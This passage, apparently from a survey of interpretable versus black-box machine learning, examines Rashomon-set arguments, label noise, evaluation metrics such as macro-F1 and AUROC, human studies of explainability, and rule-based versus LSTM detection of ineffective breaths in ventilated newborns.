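Rudin considers Hoadley's result the norm. In a 2018 preprint, published in 2019, she argued for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. Dziugaite and colleagues note that she gave examples in which interpretable models matched the state of the art, and others in which choosing one improved performance. In a 2025 paper, she restated the claim for tabular data with noisy outcomes, which the features do not fully determine. She describes her work predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, where boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. With the simpler model, engineers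 could also spot problems in the data.

Rudin attributes Breiman's different experience to the simple models he chose, mainly linear models and CART trees. A linear model cannot represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off, although a curve drawn on paper can. She also objects that he judged all decision trees by CART's results.

Her best-documented example is a loan-default dataset with 23 features, which the credit-scoring company FICO released for a competition on explaining black-box models. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report test accuracy of 72.2% for an eight-layer neural network, 72.3% for boosted trees, 73.1% for logistic regression and 73.8% for an interpretable two-layer risk model. The ranking means little because each figure has a margin of about 2 points across test folds. A single tree with seven leaves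 also reached about 72%. This is good evidence that more complex models were no more accurate on this dataset, where even the best model was wrong about a quarter of the time.

Interpretable models also perform similarly to one another on many tabular datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods, seven of them on 79 two-class datasets. One additive method had a slight lead in classification and Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly, but the others overlapped too much to rank. Trees from GOSDT, the optimising search, were much smaller than greedy trees and so easier to read, but slightly less accurate. The comparison included no black-box model, so it does not measure the accuracy gap.

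### The Rashomon-set argument

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, describes the trade-off as arising only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one. Rudin and her co-authors try to show that an accurate, interpretable model often exists, even before anyone has found it. They build on the Rashomon effect, Breiman's term for the fact that many different models often predict the same data about equally well.

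Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, set out the mathematics. For a class F and a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ}

where L(f) is the average loss of model f on the training data and L(best) is the lowest in the class. If the loss is the error rate, the best model has an error of 20% and θ is 5 points, the set contains every model with an error of up to 25%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that falls in this set.

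The argument starts with a complex model class that has a large Rashomon set and contains a simpler class. It requires every good complex model to have a simple one within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ. It also requires the loss to be smooth, meaning that two models a distance δ apart differ in loss by at most Kδ, for some constant K.

If we pack the Rashomon set with as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as will fit, every ball contains at least one simple model, because the complex model at its center has a simple neighbor within δ. If 40 balls fit, the Rashomon set contains at least 40 different simple models.

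Most of this conclusion comes from the assumption about approximation. Suppose K is 1 and δ is 0.02. The simple neighbor of the best complex model then has a loss at most 0.02 higher, however many balls fit in the Rashomon set. A large set guarantees more simple models, but the assumptions guarantee one good simple model even if the set is small.

The size of the set of good models matters more if the simple class covers only part of the complex one. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with a simple class drawn at random from 100,000 complex models. If 1% of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough to guarantee with 99% probability that the simple class can do nearly as well. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. They acknowledge that nobody would choose a simple class at random. Actual rule-based models share a particular form, so they may all fall outside the set of good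 models.

Another of their theorems covers performance on new data. It assumes that the simple class contains a model whose true error, meaning its error on all possible data, is within γ of the best complex model's. With 10,000 examples, there is then at least a 95% chance that the lowest training error in the simple class is no more than γ plus 1.2 points above the best complex model's true error. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because it concerns all possible data.

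To test the theory, Semenova and colleagues ran logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on 38 tabular classification datasets. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling 250,000 trees of depth seven for each training split, with a margin of 5 points. When the ratio was relatively large, all five algorithms had training results within about 5 points of one another, and their test results were also similar. When it was small, the algorithms performed similarly on some datasets and very differently on others.

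These results are consistent with the argument, but the 5-point tolerance is as large as many of the accuracy gaps the argument is meant to explain. None of the five algorithms was a neural network. The paper also warns that trees of depth seven may not represent other model classes well on data such as images.

### Noise as a reason for simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes that noise in the outcomes is one reason so many datasets have large Rashomon sets, and describes a chain of four steps linking the two.

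First, noise makes a model's loss more variable. A classifier with a 10% error rate has a loss of 1 on a tenth of examples and 0 on the rest, so the variance of its loss is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If a random 10% of labels flip, its measured error rises to 18% and the variance to about 0.15. Second, higher variance makes training error a less reliable guide to test error. The main term in their limit on the difference between the two errors grows with the square root of the variance, here by about 28%.

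In the third step, an analyst notices the poor test results and chooses a simpler class. The researchers simulated this on four datasets by adding label noise and choosing the depth of a CART tree by cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out parts of the training data. The chosen depth fell as noise increased. The last step is that simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios, meaning that good models make up a larger share of the class. Across 19 datasets, the ratio fell as the researchers allowed deeper trees or linear models with more features. They argue that a larger ratio makes it more likely that an even simpler good model exists.

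They also tested the effect of noise while keeping the model class fixed. On 12 datasets, they flipped up to 25% of the labels, made 25 noisy copies at each noise level, and counted the sparse trees of depth four in the Rashomon set. On average, the number of trees increased with noise. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental and lacks tight theoretical bounds.

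These experiments show that noise favors smaller trees over larger ones and makes more trees look nearly optimal. They do not measure how much less accurate a small tree is than a neural network.

### How flipped labels shrink a measured gap

Noise in the test labels reduces the measured accuracy gap even if both models stay exactly the same. Suppose a two-class model has an error rate e on correct labels, and each test label flips at random with probability r. The model appears wrong if it is wrong and the label did not flip, or if it is right and the label did flip:

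measured error = e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r = r + (1 − 2r)e

The term r is the same for every model, so the difference between two models is multiplied by 1 − 2r. A network with 95% accuracy and a rule list with 90% are 5 points apart. At r = 0.1, they score 86% and 82%, a gap of 4 points. At r = 0.25, they score 72.5% and 70%, and at r = 0.5 both score 50%.

Semenova and colleagues cite estimates that real datasets contain between 8% and 38.5% label noise. If all of this noise came from randomly flipped labels, a true accuracy gap of 5 points would measure as 4.2 points at the low end of that range and about 1.2 at the high end. Real labelling errors are rarely that uniform, and the gap changes by a different amount if they cluster on hard cases or follow one person's habits, as can happen when sleep scorers disagree.

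A small gap on noisy labels is therefore weak evidence that a simple model is as good as a complex one. In the example, the rule list still makes twice as many real mistakes as the network. Randomly flipping labels also enlarges a Rashomon set with a fixed margin. With a margin of 5 points and a quarter of the labels flipped, the set on average includes models up to 10 points worse than the best on correct labels. This probably explains part of the increase in the number of good trees on the 12 datasets.

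Noise in the training labels is different because it changes which model the learner picks. In the invented example above, suppose a random 10% of the training labels flip and the estimation errors, measured on noisy labels, still follow 40/√m and 200/√m. Measured on correct labels, they are 1/0.8 times as large, or 50/√m and 250/√m. The crossing point moves from 1,024 examples to 1,600. Between those two sizes, the noise makes the rules more accurate than the network on correct labels. With unlimited data, the network is still 5 points more accurate, because random flipping does not change which classifier is best.

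Researchers can tell the two effects apart by training on the ordinary labels and testing on a smaller set that experts have checked. If the accuracy gap between the rules and the network widens on the checked labels, noise was hiding a real difference. If the rules still match the network, a simple and accurate model exists.

### Applying the argument to sequences

The approximation assumption can fail badly for sequences. In the 100-step order problem from the previous section, each sequence has exactly one A and one B at random positions, and positive and negative cases are equally common. If a classifier uses only ten conditions, each checking for one event at one step, at least 90% of sequences satisfy none of them. The classifier must give all those sequences the same label, so its accuracy cannot exceed 60%. An LSTM can represent the correct function exactly, and many good LSTMs may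 exist, but no short rule over raw steps is close to any of them.

Counting good LSTMs could also be misleading. Reordering the units in a 64-unit layer, along with their weights, doesn't change the function computed, so a vast number of weight settings give the same function. Semenova and colleagues (2019) recognise this problem and also define a ratio that counts distinct patterns of predictions, so that a million LSTMs that label the data in the same way count as one.

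If the position of B minus the position of A is included as a feature, a rule needs only one condition and the assumption holds again. But a Rashomon set of networks trained on raw steps cannot show whether anyone has computed such a feature.

Another part of the argument doesn't apply when labels have almost no noise. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that Rashomon sets can be extremely small if a complicated function determines the labels without noise. Rudin also distinguishes noisy problems from tasks such as recognising a chair in a picture, where neural networks dominate. Sequence tasks include both kinds. Whether a patient will die in hospital depends on many events after the first 24 hours, so no model can predict it perfectly from data on those hours. An ineffective breath is visible in the airflow, so its label may contain little noise beyond the clinicians' mistakes.

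Even when labels are clean, restricting a learner to rules need not reduce accuracy, as the two-state automaton for odd counts shows. Rudin and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little label noise, on which almost any method does well because the classes are far apart. Whether there is a gap depends on whether the available rule language can express the function behind the labels simply.

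Copying a trained network with rules is harder than learning rules from data, because the network's outputs are noise-free labels from a function that is often complicated. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between simplicity and fidelity when rules approximate an existing model, even on tasks where rules trained on the original labels would do well. A rule set's low fidelity to an LSTM does not prove that rules must be less accurate than the LSTM on the task itself.

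The experiments behind the Rashomon argument use tables, which often contain precomputed temporal features, such as the number of credit inquiries in the last six months in the FICO data. Each applicant's history was a sequence of events, which an analyst reduced to the 23 numbers that both the seven-leaf tree and the neural network used. The two models' similar scores show that the network gained little from those numbers beyond what the tree used, but not what an LSTM could have learned from the full history.

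An accuracy gap on sequences can therefore have two sources. Suppose an LSTM reaches 90% on the raw sequence, a black-box model reaches 84% on a table of temporal features, and a rule list reaches 83% on the same table. The restriction to rules accounts for only 1 point of the 7-point gap. The other 6 come from the change of input and model together, and better features might recover some or all of them. The tabular studies mainly provide evidence about the loss from restricting the model to rules.

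## How accuracy and explainability are measured

The size of an accuracy gap depends partly on the metric, because the same outputs get different scores under different metrics. Explainability is harder to measure. Some researchers count the parts of a model and others ask people to use it, and the two approaches often give different results.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and AUROC

Suppose a decision tree of depth two sorts 200 ventilator breaths, 20 of them ineffective, into its four leaves. Each leaf's score is the share of its breaths that are ineffective. (In practice these shares would come from separate training data.)

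| Leaf | Ineffective breaths | Normal breaths | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| B | 6 | 27 | 18% |
| C | 1 | 54 | 2% |
| D | 1 | 90 | 1% |

A cut-off turns the tree's scores into labels. At the usual cut-off of 50%, only leaf A raises an alarm. The confusion matrix, which counts each combination of true label and output, then shows 12 ineffective breaths caught, 8 missed, 9 false alarms and 171 normal breaths passed. At a cut-off of 10%, leaf B also raises an alarm, and the counts become 18 caught, 2 missed, 36 false alarms and 144 passed.

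| Metric | 50% cut-off | 10% cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 81.0% |
| Sensitivity (share of ineffective breaths caught) | 60% | 90% |
| Specificity (share of normal breaths passed) | 95% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Mean of sensitivity and specificity | 0.775 | 0.85 |

The tree is more accurate with the 50% cut-off, but it then misses 8 of the 20 ineffective breaths. A model that classified every breath as normal would detect none of them, yet its accuracy would be 90%, only 1.5 percentage points lower.

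The F1 score for a class is twice the number of breaths correctly given that label, divided by the sum of the number given the label and the number that truly have it. At the 50% cut-off, F1 is 24/41, or 0.59, for ineffective breaths and 342/359, or 0.95, for normal ones. Macro-F1 is the average of these two scores, 0.77.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that macro-F1 depends on how common each class is, even though it gives the classes equal weight. If half of the breaths were ineffective and the tree's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, macro-F1 would rise from 0.68 to 0.85 at the 10% cut-off and stay at about 0.77 at the 50% cut-off. The 10% cut-off would then become the better one by this measure. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, was used for the animal tracks and does not depend on the mix of classes.

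Researchers also use the name macro-F1 for two different formulas. The less common one averages precision (the share of cases assigned to a class that belong to it) and recall (the share of a class's cases that the model finds) separately over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the 10% cut-off, it gives 0.74 instead of 0.68. According to Opitz, the two formulas' scores can differ by as much as 0.5, so macro-F1 scores from different papers may not be comparable.

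AUROC uses the scores without a cut-off. *Machine Learning Classifiers Do Not Improve the Prediction of Academic Risk* (2018) describes it as an average over all pairs of one positive and one negative case. A pair counts 1 if the positive case has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise. The 200 breaths form 20 × 180 = 3,600 pairs. The tree's total over these pairs is 3,213, so its AUROC is 3,213/3,600, or 0.89.

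If a researcher computes AUROC from the tree's yes-or-no labels instead, many more pairs tie. Write s for sensitivity and p for specificity. The positive case gets a yes and the negative case a no in a share sp of the pairs. Both get a yes in a share s(1 − p), and both get a no in a share (1 − s)p. Therefore

AUROC = sp + ½[s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p] = ½(s + p)

At the 50% cut-off, this is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, 0.775. On the rough scale in *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics*, the tree would be "fair" at 0.775 and "good" at 0.89.

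Computing a tree's AUROC from its labels instead of its leaf scores can greatly exaggerate the accuracy gap between the tree and a network. Suppose a network's continuous scores give it an AUROC of 0.91. The gap is about 2 points if the researcher uses the tree's leaf scores and 13.5 points if they use its labels. The AUROC figures on newborns' breaths in the section on medical sensor signals may have the same problem.

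Even with leaf scores, a tree remains at some disadvantage. A tree of depth two has at most four distinct scores, so breaths in the same leaf always tie, whereas a network can give almost every breath a different score. In the example, 414 of the 3,600 pairs tie, and perfect ordering within the leaves would add almost 6 points to the AUROC. This matters if staff review breaths in order of risk, but not if the ventilator uses only a yes-or-no label, because two models with different AUROCs can still give identical labels at the chosen cut-off.

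In *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024), Baker, Bosch and colleagues defend AUROC against a critique published the year before, but they too advise reporting it alongside other metrics. The best addition is usually a metric that matches how people will use the model. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues trained classifiers to find students at risk of failing and houses above a certain price. They assumed that a school could tutor only a quarter of the students and an assessor could inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they also measured precision at 25%, the share of predicted positives in the highest-scoring quarter that are true positives.

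For the houses, the best black-box model scored 1 point higher than the best interpretable one on accuracy (0.89 against 0.88) and 7 points higher on precision at 25% (0.85 against 0.78). For the students, the best black-box and interpretable models were within a point of each other on both metrics, but the best interpretable model was logistic regression. The decision tree, the only rule-based model in the comparison, was 7 points behind the best black-box model on accuracy and 19 points behind on precision at 25%.

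The AUROC figures for the houses need more caution. An AUROC computed from yes-or-no outputs equals the mean of sensitivity and specificity. About a quarter of the houses were above the price limit, so the accuracy of 0.89 and F1 score of 0.77 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, imply a sensitivity of about 0.74 and a specificity of about 0.94. Their mean is 0.84, the same as the published AUROC. The decision tree's mean also matches its published AUROC, at 0.79, but logistic regression's mean is 0.81 and its published AUROC is 0.85. Bell and colleagues therefore probably computed most of these AUROCs from yes-or-no outputs, and logistic regression's 0.01 lead over XGBoost may reflect only a difference in calculation.

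### Conditions for a fair comparison

The models should also be tested under the same conditions. Breaths from the same infant resemble each other, so a random split puts similar breaths in both the training and test data. A network with thousands of weights can gain accuracy by learning patterns specific to those infants, and may lose that advantage on a new infant. Keeping all of a person's sequences in either the training or the test data prevents this.

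Records of hospital stays or permit applications also need to be split carefully into training and test sets. In *Explainability in Process Outcome Prediction*, Stevens and De Smedt (2022) predicted how such cases would end from their first few events. Each case produced many examples, one for its first event, one for its first two, and so on. A random split would have put examples from the same case in both sets. Stevens and De Smedt instead trained on earlier cases and tested on later ones, and removed any training events that fell within the test period.

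It is difficult to give two models the same information when one takes a table as input and the other takes a sequence. In a study by Stevens and De Smedt, the simpler models received counts and summary statistics, while an LSTM and a convolutional network received the events in order. For one dataset of building permits, the simpler models had 389 columns and the networks had 29 inputs per event. The researchers suggest that lacking these summaries may have put the networks at a disadvantage.

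Information from the future can also distort a comparison. The student data in Bell's study included absences and past failures added up over three years, including the year the models had to predict. This could have changed the gap between the models, although Bell and colleagues considered it harmless because it made the task easier for all of them. If a leaked feature almost determines the answer, a single condition on it can do nearly as well as a complex model, which hides any difference the two would show without the leak.

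The models being compared should also be tuned with equal effort. Bell and colleagues searched a large grid of settings for every classifier and repeated the evaluation with different random seeds and ways of splitting the data. Stevens and De Smedt chose settings with four-fold cross-validation for the simpler models and ten-fold for the networks, and capped one network setting at a value based on earlier work. Such differences in procedure might produce an accuracy gap in either direction.

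A weak baseline exaggerates another model's advantage. In *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022) trained five kinds of model to detect tumors in 3,762 brain scans. Since 2,079 of the scans showed no tumor, always answering "no tumor" would be right 55.3% of the time. Linear regression did worse than that, at 44.5%, and the decision tree only slightly better, at 58.0%, while the convolutional network reached 89.4%. But the tree tested individual pixels, and the same pixel can show the tumor in one scan and healthy tissue in another. The 31-point gap between the tree and the network is therefore weak evidence of how rules would do with measurements such as the size of a bright region.

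Small test sets and random starting weights make single results unreliable. On 200 independent breaths, a model with a true accuracy of 90% will often score 2 points higher or lower by chance. Herm and colleagues also used records of 303 people, some with heart disease, and divided them into 15 test groups of about 20, so one person changes a group's score by about 5 points. The neural network averaged 84.4% and the decision tree 73.9%, but scores varied so much between groups that the difference was not statistically significant.

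### Measures computed from the model

The simplest way to measure how readable a rule-based model is is to count its rules and conditions. The breathing rule from the first section is one rule with two conditions. But in a rule list, a reader has to check the first nine rules before applying the tenth, even if the tenth has only one condition.

Path length is the number of conditions checked for a single case. In a list of two one-condition rules, if 60% of cases meet the first condition, the average path length is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 conditions. The average depends on the data as well as the model, because a different mix of cases could raise it.

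A model with fewer rules or leaves can still need more tests per case. A full tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, but every case needs seven tests. A list of 20 one-condition rules has 21 endings, and if each is equally common, the average case needs about 11 tests. The list is easier to print on a card and audit as a whole, while the tree gives shorter reasons for its decisions on average. The section on combining rules with a trained network includes curves of tree size against AUROC.

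Networks have no rules to count, so Stevens and De Smedt counted attributes instead. For a logistic regression, they counted the attributes with non-zero weights, and for a black box, those with non-zero weights in a post-hoc explanation. To measure how strongly predictions depend on one type of attribute, they replaced every value of that type with a different, randomly chosen one and computed the share of predictions that changed.

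The two measures rank the seven models very differently on building permit data from one municipality. The right-hand column shows the effect of scrambling the attributes that record which activities had taken place.

| Model | Attributes used | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted rules | 6 | 94.8% |
| LSTM | 13 | almost none |
| Convolutional network | 13 | almost none |
| Logistic regression | 15 | 95.8% |
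| XGBoost | 135 | 91.8% |
| Tree with a logistic regression in each leaf | 223.5 | 98.8% |
| Random forest | 342 | 90.3% |

The weighted rules are the simplest model by number of attributes, and the random forest is the most complex. Stevens and De Smedt introduce sensitivity to scrambling as another measure of complexity. If low sensitivity means a simpler model, the two networks are the simplest, and the random forest is simpler than the rules. Yet Stevens and De Smedt praise the rule model for combining few attributes with high sensitivity, because the attributes it uses matter. The label in this dataset depends on whether one activity follows another, so if a model had learned the real pattern, its predictions should change when the activities are scrambled.

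Neither column is fully comparable across models. The LSTM's 13 attributes are whole series of values, while each of the rule model's six attributes is a single number. If scrambling the activities doesn't change an LSTM's predictions, the model may not be using the activities, or it may be getting the same information from attributes that Stevens and De Smedt left unchanged.

Fidelity can also mislead when one class is rare. Suppose a network flags 21 of 200 breaths as ineffective. The rule "every breath is normal" agrees with the network on the other 179, a fidelity of 89.5%, but explains none of the flagged breaths. Reporting fidelity separately for each class the network predicts would reveal this, because the rule's fidelity is 100% for normal breaths and 0% for ineffective ones.

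An explanation can match every output of a model for the wrong reasons. Stevens and De Smedt therefore compared two rankings of the attributes, one from the explanation and one from how much the model's error increases when each attribute is scrambled. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings agree completely. On the building permits, the weighted rules scored 0.91, the LSTM 0.40 and the convolutional network −0.07. But logistic regression scored only 0.47, although its weights show exactly how it computes every prediction. XGBoost, with a post-hoc explanation, scored almost the same (0.45). The measure evidently captures something other than how faithful the explanation is to the model. Logistic regression may score low because scrambling an attribute that rarely varies has little effect on the error, even if the attribute has a large weight.

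*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of standard quantitative measures among the field's main problems. It also cites the view that a good explanation must be both accurate about the model and understandable to people. Counting rules or attributes cannot establish that people understand an explanation.

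### Experiments with people

Bell and colleagues tested understanding directly, using 168 people who worked in schools for the student task and 168 who worked in real estate for the housing task. Each person saw one interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and one black box (a random forest), in random order. For both models, participants saw how important each feature was overall. With the interpretable model, they also saw the tree diagram or the linear formula. With the random forest, some also saw a SHAP chart, a post-hoc explanation that divides a single prediction among the features.

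For each model, participants then predicted its output for one student or house and named the feature that most influenced its outputs overall. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

Neither task showed a significant difference between black boxes and interpretable models. The p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the two kinds of model were equal) was 0.30 in both groups for predicting outputs, and 0.09 and 0.11 for naming the feature. However, participants rated the interpretable models as significantly more confusing. Those who felt confused did much worse at predicting outputs, except with the random forest shown without a SHAP chart. Bell and colleagues suggest that extra information overloaded them.

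Participants did worst with the tree when they had to name the most important feature. In the housing group, 75 of the 88 people who saw the random forest with SHAP chose the house's grade, as did 71 of the 84 who saw the linear regression. Of the 76 who saw the tree, only 20 chose grade, and 54 chose one of two measures of the house's size. Bell and colleagues found that people often picked the feature at the top of the tree or at one of its ends, despite instructions that explained feature importance.

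These results are good evidence that a tree diagram is not automatically easy to use, but weaker evidence that black boxes are equally understandable. With one question per task and model, a non-significant result does not rule out a moderate difference. Participants also knew which features mattered most, so they could often guess the output from a student's earlier grade without understanding how the model combined it with other features. Asking for the most important feature overall also suits a linear formula better than a tree, in which different features decide different cases. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some participants answered for the case in front of them, which probably lowered the scores.

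The study also left out the tasks where readable rules should help most, such as finding a mistake in the model or working out what would change a decision. A teacher can predict that a model will fail a student with low grades without noticing that it also penalizes something irrelevant. Bell and colleagues say their participants understood what a black box does without knowing how it works.

Herm and colleagues measured people's impressions instead. They showed medical students each model's own form of explanation and asked them to rate it from 1 to 7. The students did not see the models' accuracy. The medians below come from 100 students for the heart-disease data and 101 for the brain scans.

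| Model | Rating, heart data | Rating, brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6 | 4 |
| Random forest | 5 | 4 |
| Linear regression | 4 | 3 |
| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 3 |
| Neural network | 2 | 2 |

The two tree-based models have the highest explainability ratings, followed by the two models based on weights and then the neural network. Herm and colleagues conclude that explainability does not fall steadily as accuracy rises. Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study with four datasets. The random forest's rating is probably too high, though, because the students did not see all of its 100 trees.

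In a second experiment, 98 people rated post-hoc explanations of the same network for brain scans. Without an explanation, the median rating was 2. Highlighting the area that led to the decision raised it to 6, as did showing similar scans with their predictions. Highlighted scans were therefore rated higher than the decision tree had been for the same task. But nobody tested whether the highlights improved the students' decisions, and a high rating may mean only that the picture matches what the viewer expected.

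There is less direct evidence on rule length. Bell and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Allahyari and Lavesson in which people understood models less well as the models became more complex, and decision trees were among the best-understood types. They also cite research in which longer explanations reduced people's sense of understanding. These findings support keeping rules short, but they do not establish the length at which a rule list stops being readable. That limit presumably also depends on how much time the reader has, whether ten seconds at a bedside or an afternoon to audit the model. None of the models in the experiments by Bell or Herm took sequences as input, so the results provide little evidence about how people cope with conditions on order and duration.

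### Whether people understand the features

A short rule explains little if the reader doesn't know what its feature means. Suppose a rule classes a breath as ineffective if "feature 17" exceeds 0.4, where feature 17 is the output of a learned filter. By every count above, this rule is better than the clinicians' breathing rule, because it has one condition and one attribute instead of two. The feature could even be an LSTM's estimated probability that the breath is ineffective. The rule "ineffective if the LSTM's output exceeds 0.5" has one condition and is as accurate as the LSTM, but the reader learns nothing about the breath from it.

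The brain scans are a milder case. The decision tree's rating fell from 6 to 4 when its conditions were about pixels instead of medical measurements, although people read the diagram in the same way. (Different students rated the two trees, so the comparison is not exact.)

*Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people understood the features themselves. The features came from two datasets, one on customers leaving a phone company and the other on telling smokers from non-smokers using body measurements. Participants rated each feature on several statements about what it means, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome. After removing incomplete and very fast responses, the researchers had 54 participants and about 13 ratings per feature. They converted the ratings into a difficulty score from 1 (easiest to understand) to 5 (hardest).

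Features with familiar names could still be hard to understand. The hardest feature in the smoking data was "hearing (left)", with a score of 3.38, and the hardest in the phone data was "partner", with 2.88. Rossberg and colleagues suspect that people knew the words but not the scale of measurement. Similarly, a rule such as "the rises add up to more than 2 units" uses plain language, but a nurse also needs to know the unit and how large a normal value is.

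To choose easier features, Rossberg and colleagues took the ten most predictive and kept the five that people understood best. Compared with keeping the five most predictive, this lowered the balanced accuracy of decision trees from 74.6% to 73.1% on the phone data and from 76.1% to 75.6% on the smoking data. The average cost fell from 2.15 to 1.84 and from 2.56 to 2.20, respectively. For random forests, accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, rising on one dataset and falling on the other.

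The loss and the improvement in understanding are both small, and each accuracy figure comes from one split of the data. In the smoking task, waist size, fasting blood sugar and LDL cholesterol replaced triglycerides and two liver enzymes, so the list still contained a medical abbreviation. The researchers did not test the final explanations on users. Some were awkward to read, such as one in which a customer's contract category "is not One year", which appeared because the software had turned each contract type into a separate yes-or-no feature.

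Whether a feature is understandable also depends on the reader. The 54 participants came from the general public, and doctors would probably have rated the liver enzymes as easy to understand. Rossberg and colleagues therefore recommend collecting ratings from the people who will use the explanations. For a rule on temporal features, those people would have to judge both a feature's name and how it is calculated. For example, "largest rise" could mean the rise between two readings or over a longer stretch.

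An unfamiliar feature can still be useful if it has a definition. A patient who has never heard of a liver enzyme can look it up, ask for another blood test and check whether the rule gives the same answer. The patient can't check "Feature 17" independently, because recomputing it requires running the network again.

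## Comparisons on medical sensor signals

On recordings from ten ventilated newborns, the two-feature rule for detecting ineffective efforts was 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate than an LSTM. Researchers have also compared readable and black-box models on data from ventilated adults, wearable sensors and simulated insulin pumps. The results range from a clear lead for networks to a clear lead for rules, and much of the variation comes from the features and thresholds in the readable model.

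### Ineffective efforts in newborns

Oprea and colleagues had 2,665 labelled breaths, of which 1,428 contained an ineffective effort. They rescaled each breath's flow to run from −1 to 1, stretched or shortened the breath to one of four standard lengths, and smoothed it lightly. They computed several candidate features from the rises in outflow and plotted each for the two classes. Only the breathing rule's two features, the largest relative rise and the total rise, separated the classes well. A decision tree of depth two learned its thresholds from 2,132 breaths, which left 533 for testing.

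The LSTM used the same split and came from earlier work by Oprea, Stegemann and colleagues (2024), *Detecting Ineffective Efforts during Expiration for Neonates with Attention RNNs*. They tried several recurrent networks, all more than 90% accurate. The LSTMs did only slightly better than simple recurrent networks, so the gated memory seems to have added little on sequences this short.

The table gives the ten-fold cross-validation averages and the test results of the best model from those ten rounds. The last row is calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity.

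| Measure | Tree, cross-validated | LSTM, cross-validated | Tree, test | LSTM, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Sensitivity | 92.0% | 92.2% | 96.5% | 93.0% |
| Specificity | 83.3% | 86.0% | 83.9% | 91.1% |
| AUROC | 91.5 | 95.4 | 90.2 | 97.4 |
| Mean of sensitivity and specificity | 87.7 | 89.1 | 90.2 | 92.1 |

Based on the percentages, the LSTM made 42 mistakes on the 533 test breaths and the tree made about 50. The LSTM missed 20 ineffective efforts and raised 22 false alarms, whereas the tree missed about 10 and raised about 40. A difference of eight mistakes would be statistically significant only if the tree had also made nearly all of the LSTM's mistakes. Oprea and colleagues report that the mistakes overlapped only partly, so chance could explain the accuracy gap. Breaths from the same infant also resemble each other, so they provide weaker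 evidence than 533 independent breaths would.

The accuracy gap also depends on how common ineffective efforts are. They made up more than half of this dataset, and this favors the tree because most of its mistakes are false alarms on normal breaths. Suppose only 10% of breaths were ineffective and both models kept their test sensitivity and specificity. In 1,000 breaths, the tree would catch 97 of the 100 ineffective efforts and raise 145 false alarms, while the LSTM would catch 93 and raise 80. The accuracy gap would then be about 6 points instead of 1.5. With the cross-validated figures, it would be about 2.4 points. Oprea and colleagues report that specificity is the weakest measure for both models and warn of alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding after too many false alarms.

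### The AUROC figures for newborns

The gap in test AUROC is much larger, at 7.2 points (90.2 for the tree and 97.4 for the LSTM), but the researchers probably calculated the two values differently. The tree's AUROC equals the mean of its sensitivity and specificity to two decimal places (90.20), as it would if calculated from yes-or-no outputs. For the LSTM, that mean is about 92.1, so its AUROC must come from continuous scores. If both AUROCs came from yes-or-no outputs, the gap would be less than 2 points.

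This explanation is an inference, and the cross-validated figures do not fit it. In cross-validation, the tree's AUROC was 91.5, while the mean of its sensitivity and specificity was 87.7. Variation between the ten rounds cannot explain the difference, because two numbers that matched in every round would have the same average. Perhaps the researchers used the tree's leaf scores in cross-validation and its labels in the final test. If so, the LSTM's 3.9-point lead in cross-validation is the better estimate of how much better it ranks breaths by risk, though some of that lead would still come from ties between breaths in the same leaf.

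### How much data the newborn models needed

Oprea and colleagues also trained both models on random fractions of the training set, ten times for each fraction. The LSTM needed 60% of the data (about 1,280 breaths) to match the average accuracy that the tree reached with 20% (about 430 breaths). A lower estimation error for the tree would produce this pattern.

These figures probably overstate the saving in labelled data, because the researchers had already used labelled breaths to choose the two features. Random samples of this size would normally include breaths from most of the ten infants, so the experiment shows how many breaths each model needs from a fixed group of patients, but not how many patients it needs.

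The tree trained in 0.004 seconds and the LSTM in almost 20 minutes. Both can classify a breath in less time than the breath lasts. Oprea and colleagues point out that the tree might detect an ineffective effort before the breath ends, because software can update the largest rise and the sum of the rises with each new reading.

The researchers did not test either model on infants from another hospital, and they do not say in the comparison whether the same infants contributed breaths to both the training and the test data. If the same infants were in both, the LSTM's lead could shrink on new infants. The tree's accuracy varied less from round to round, which the researchers take as a possible sign that it generalises better. They also found a few similar breaths with different labels, so some of the apparent mistakes by both models may be labelling mistakes. People can read the tree's two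 features and use them to find such inconsistencies.

### Ventilator data from adults

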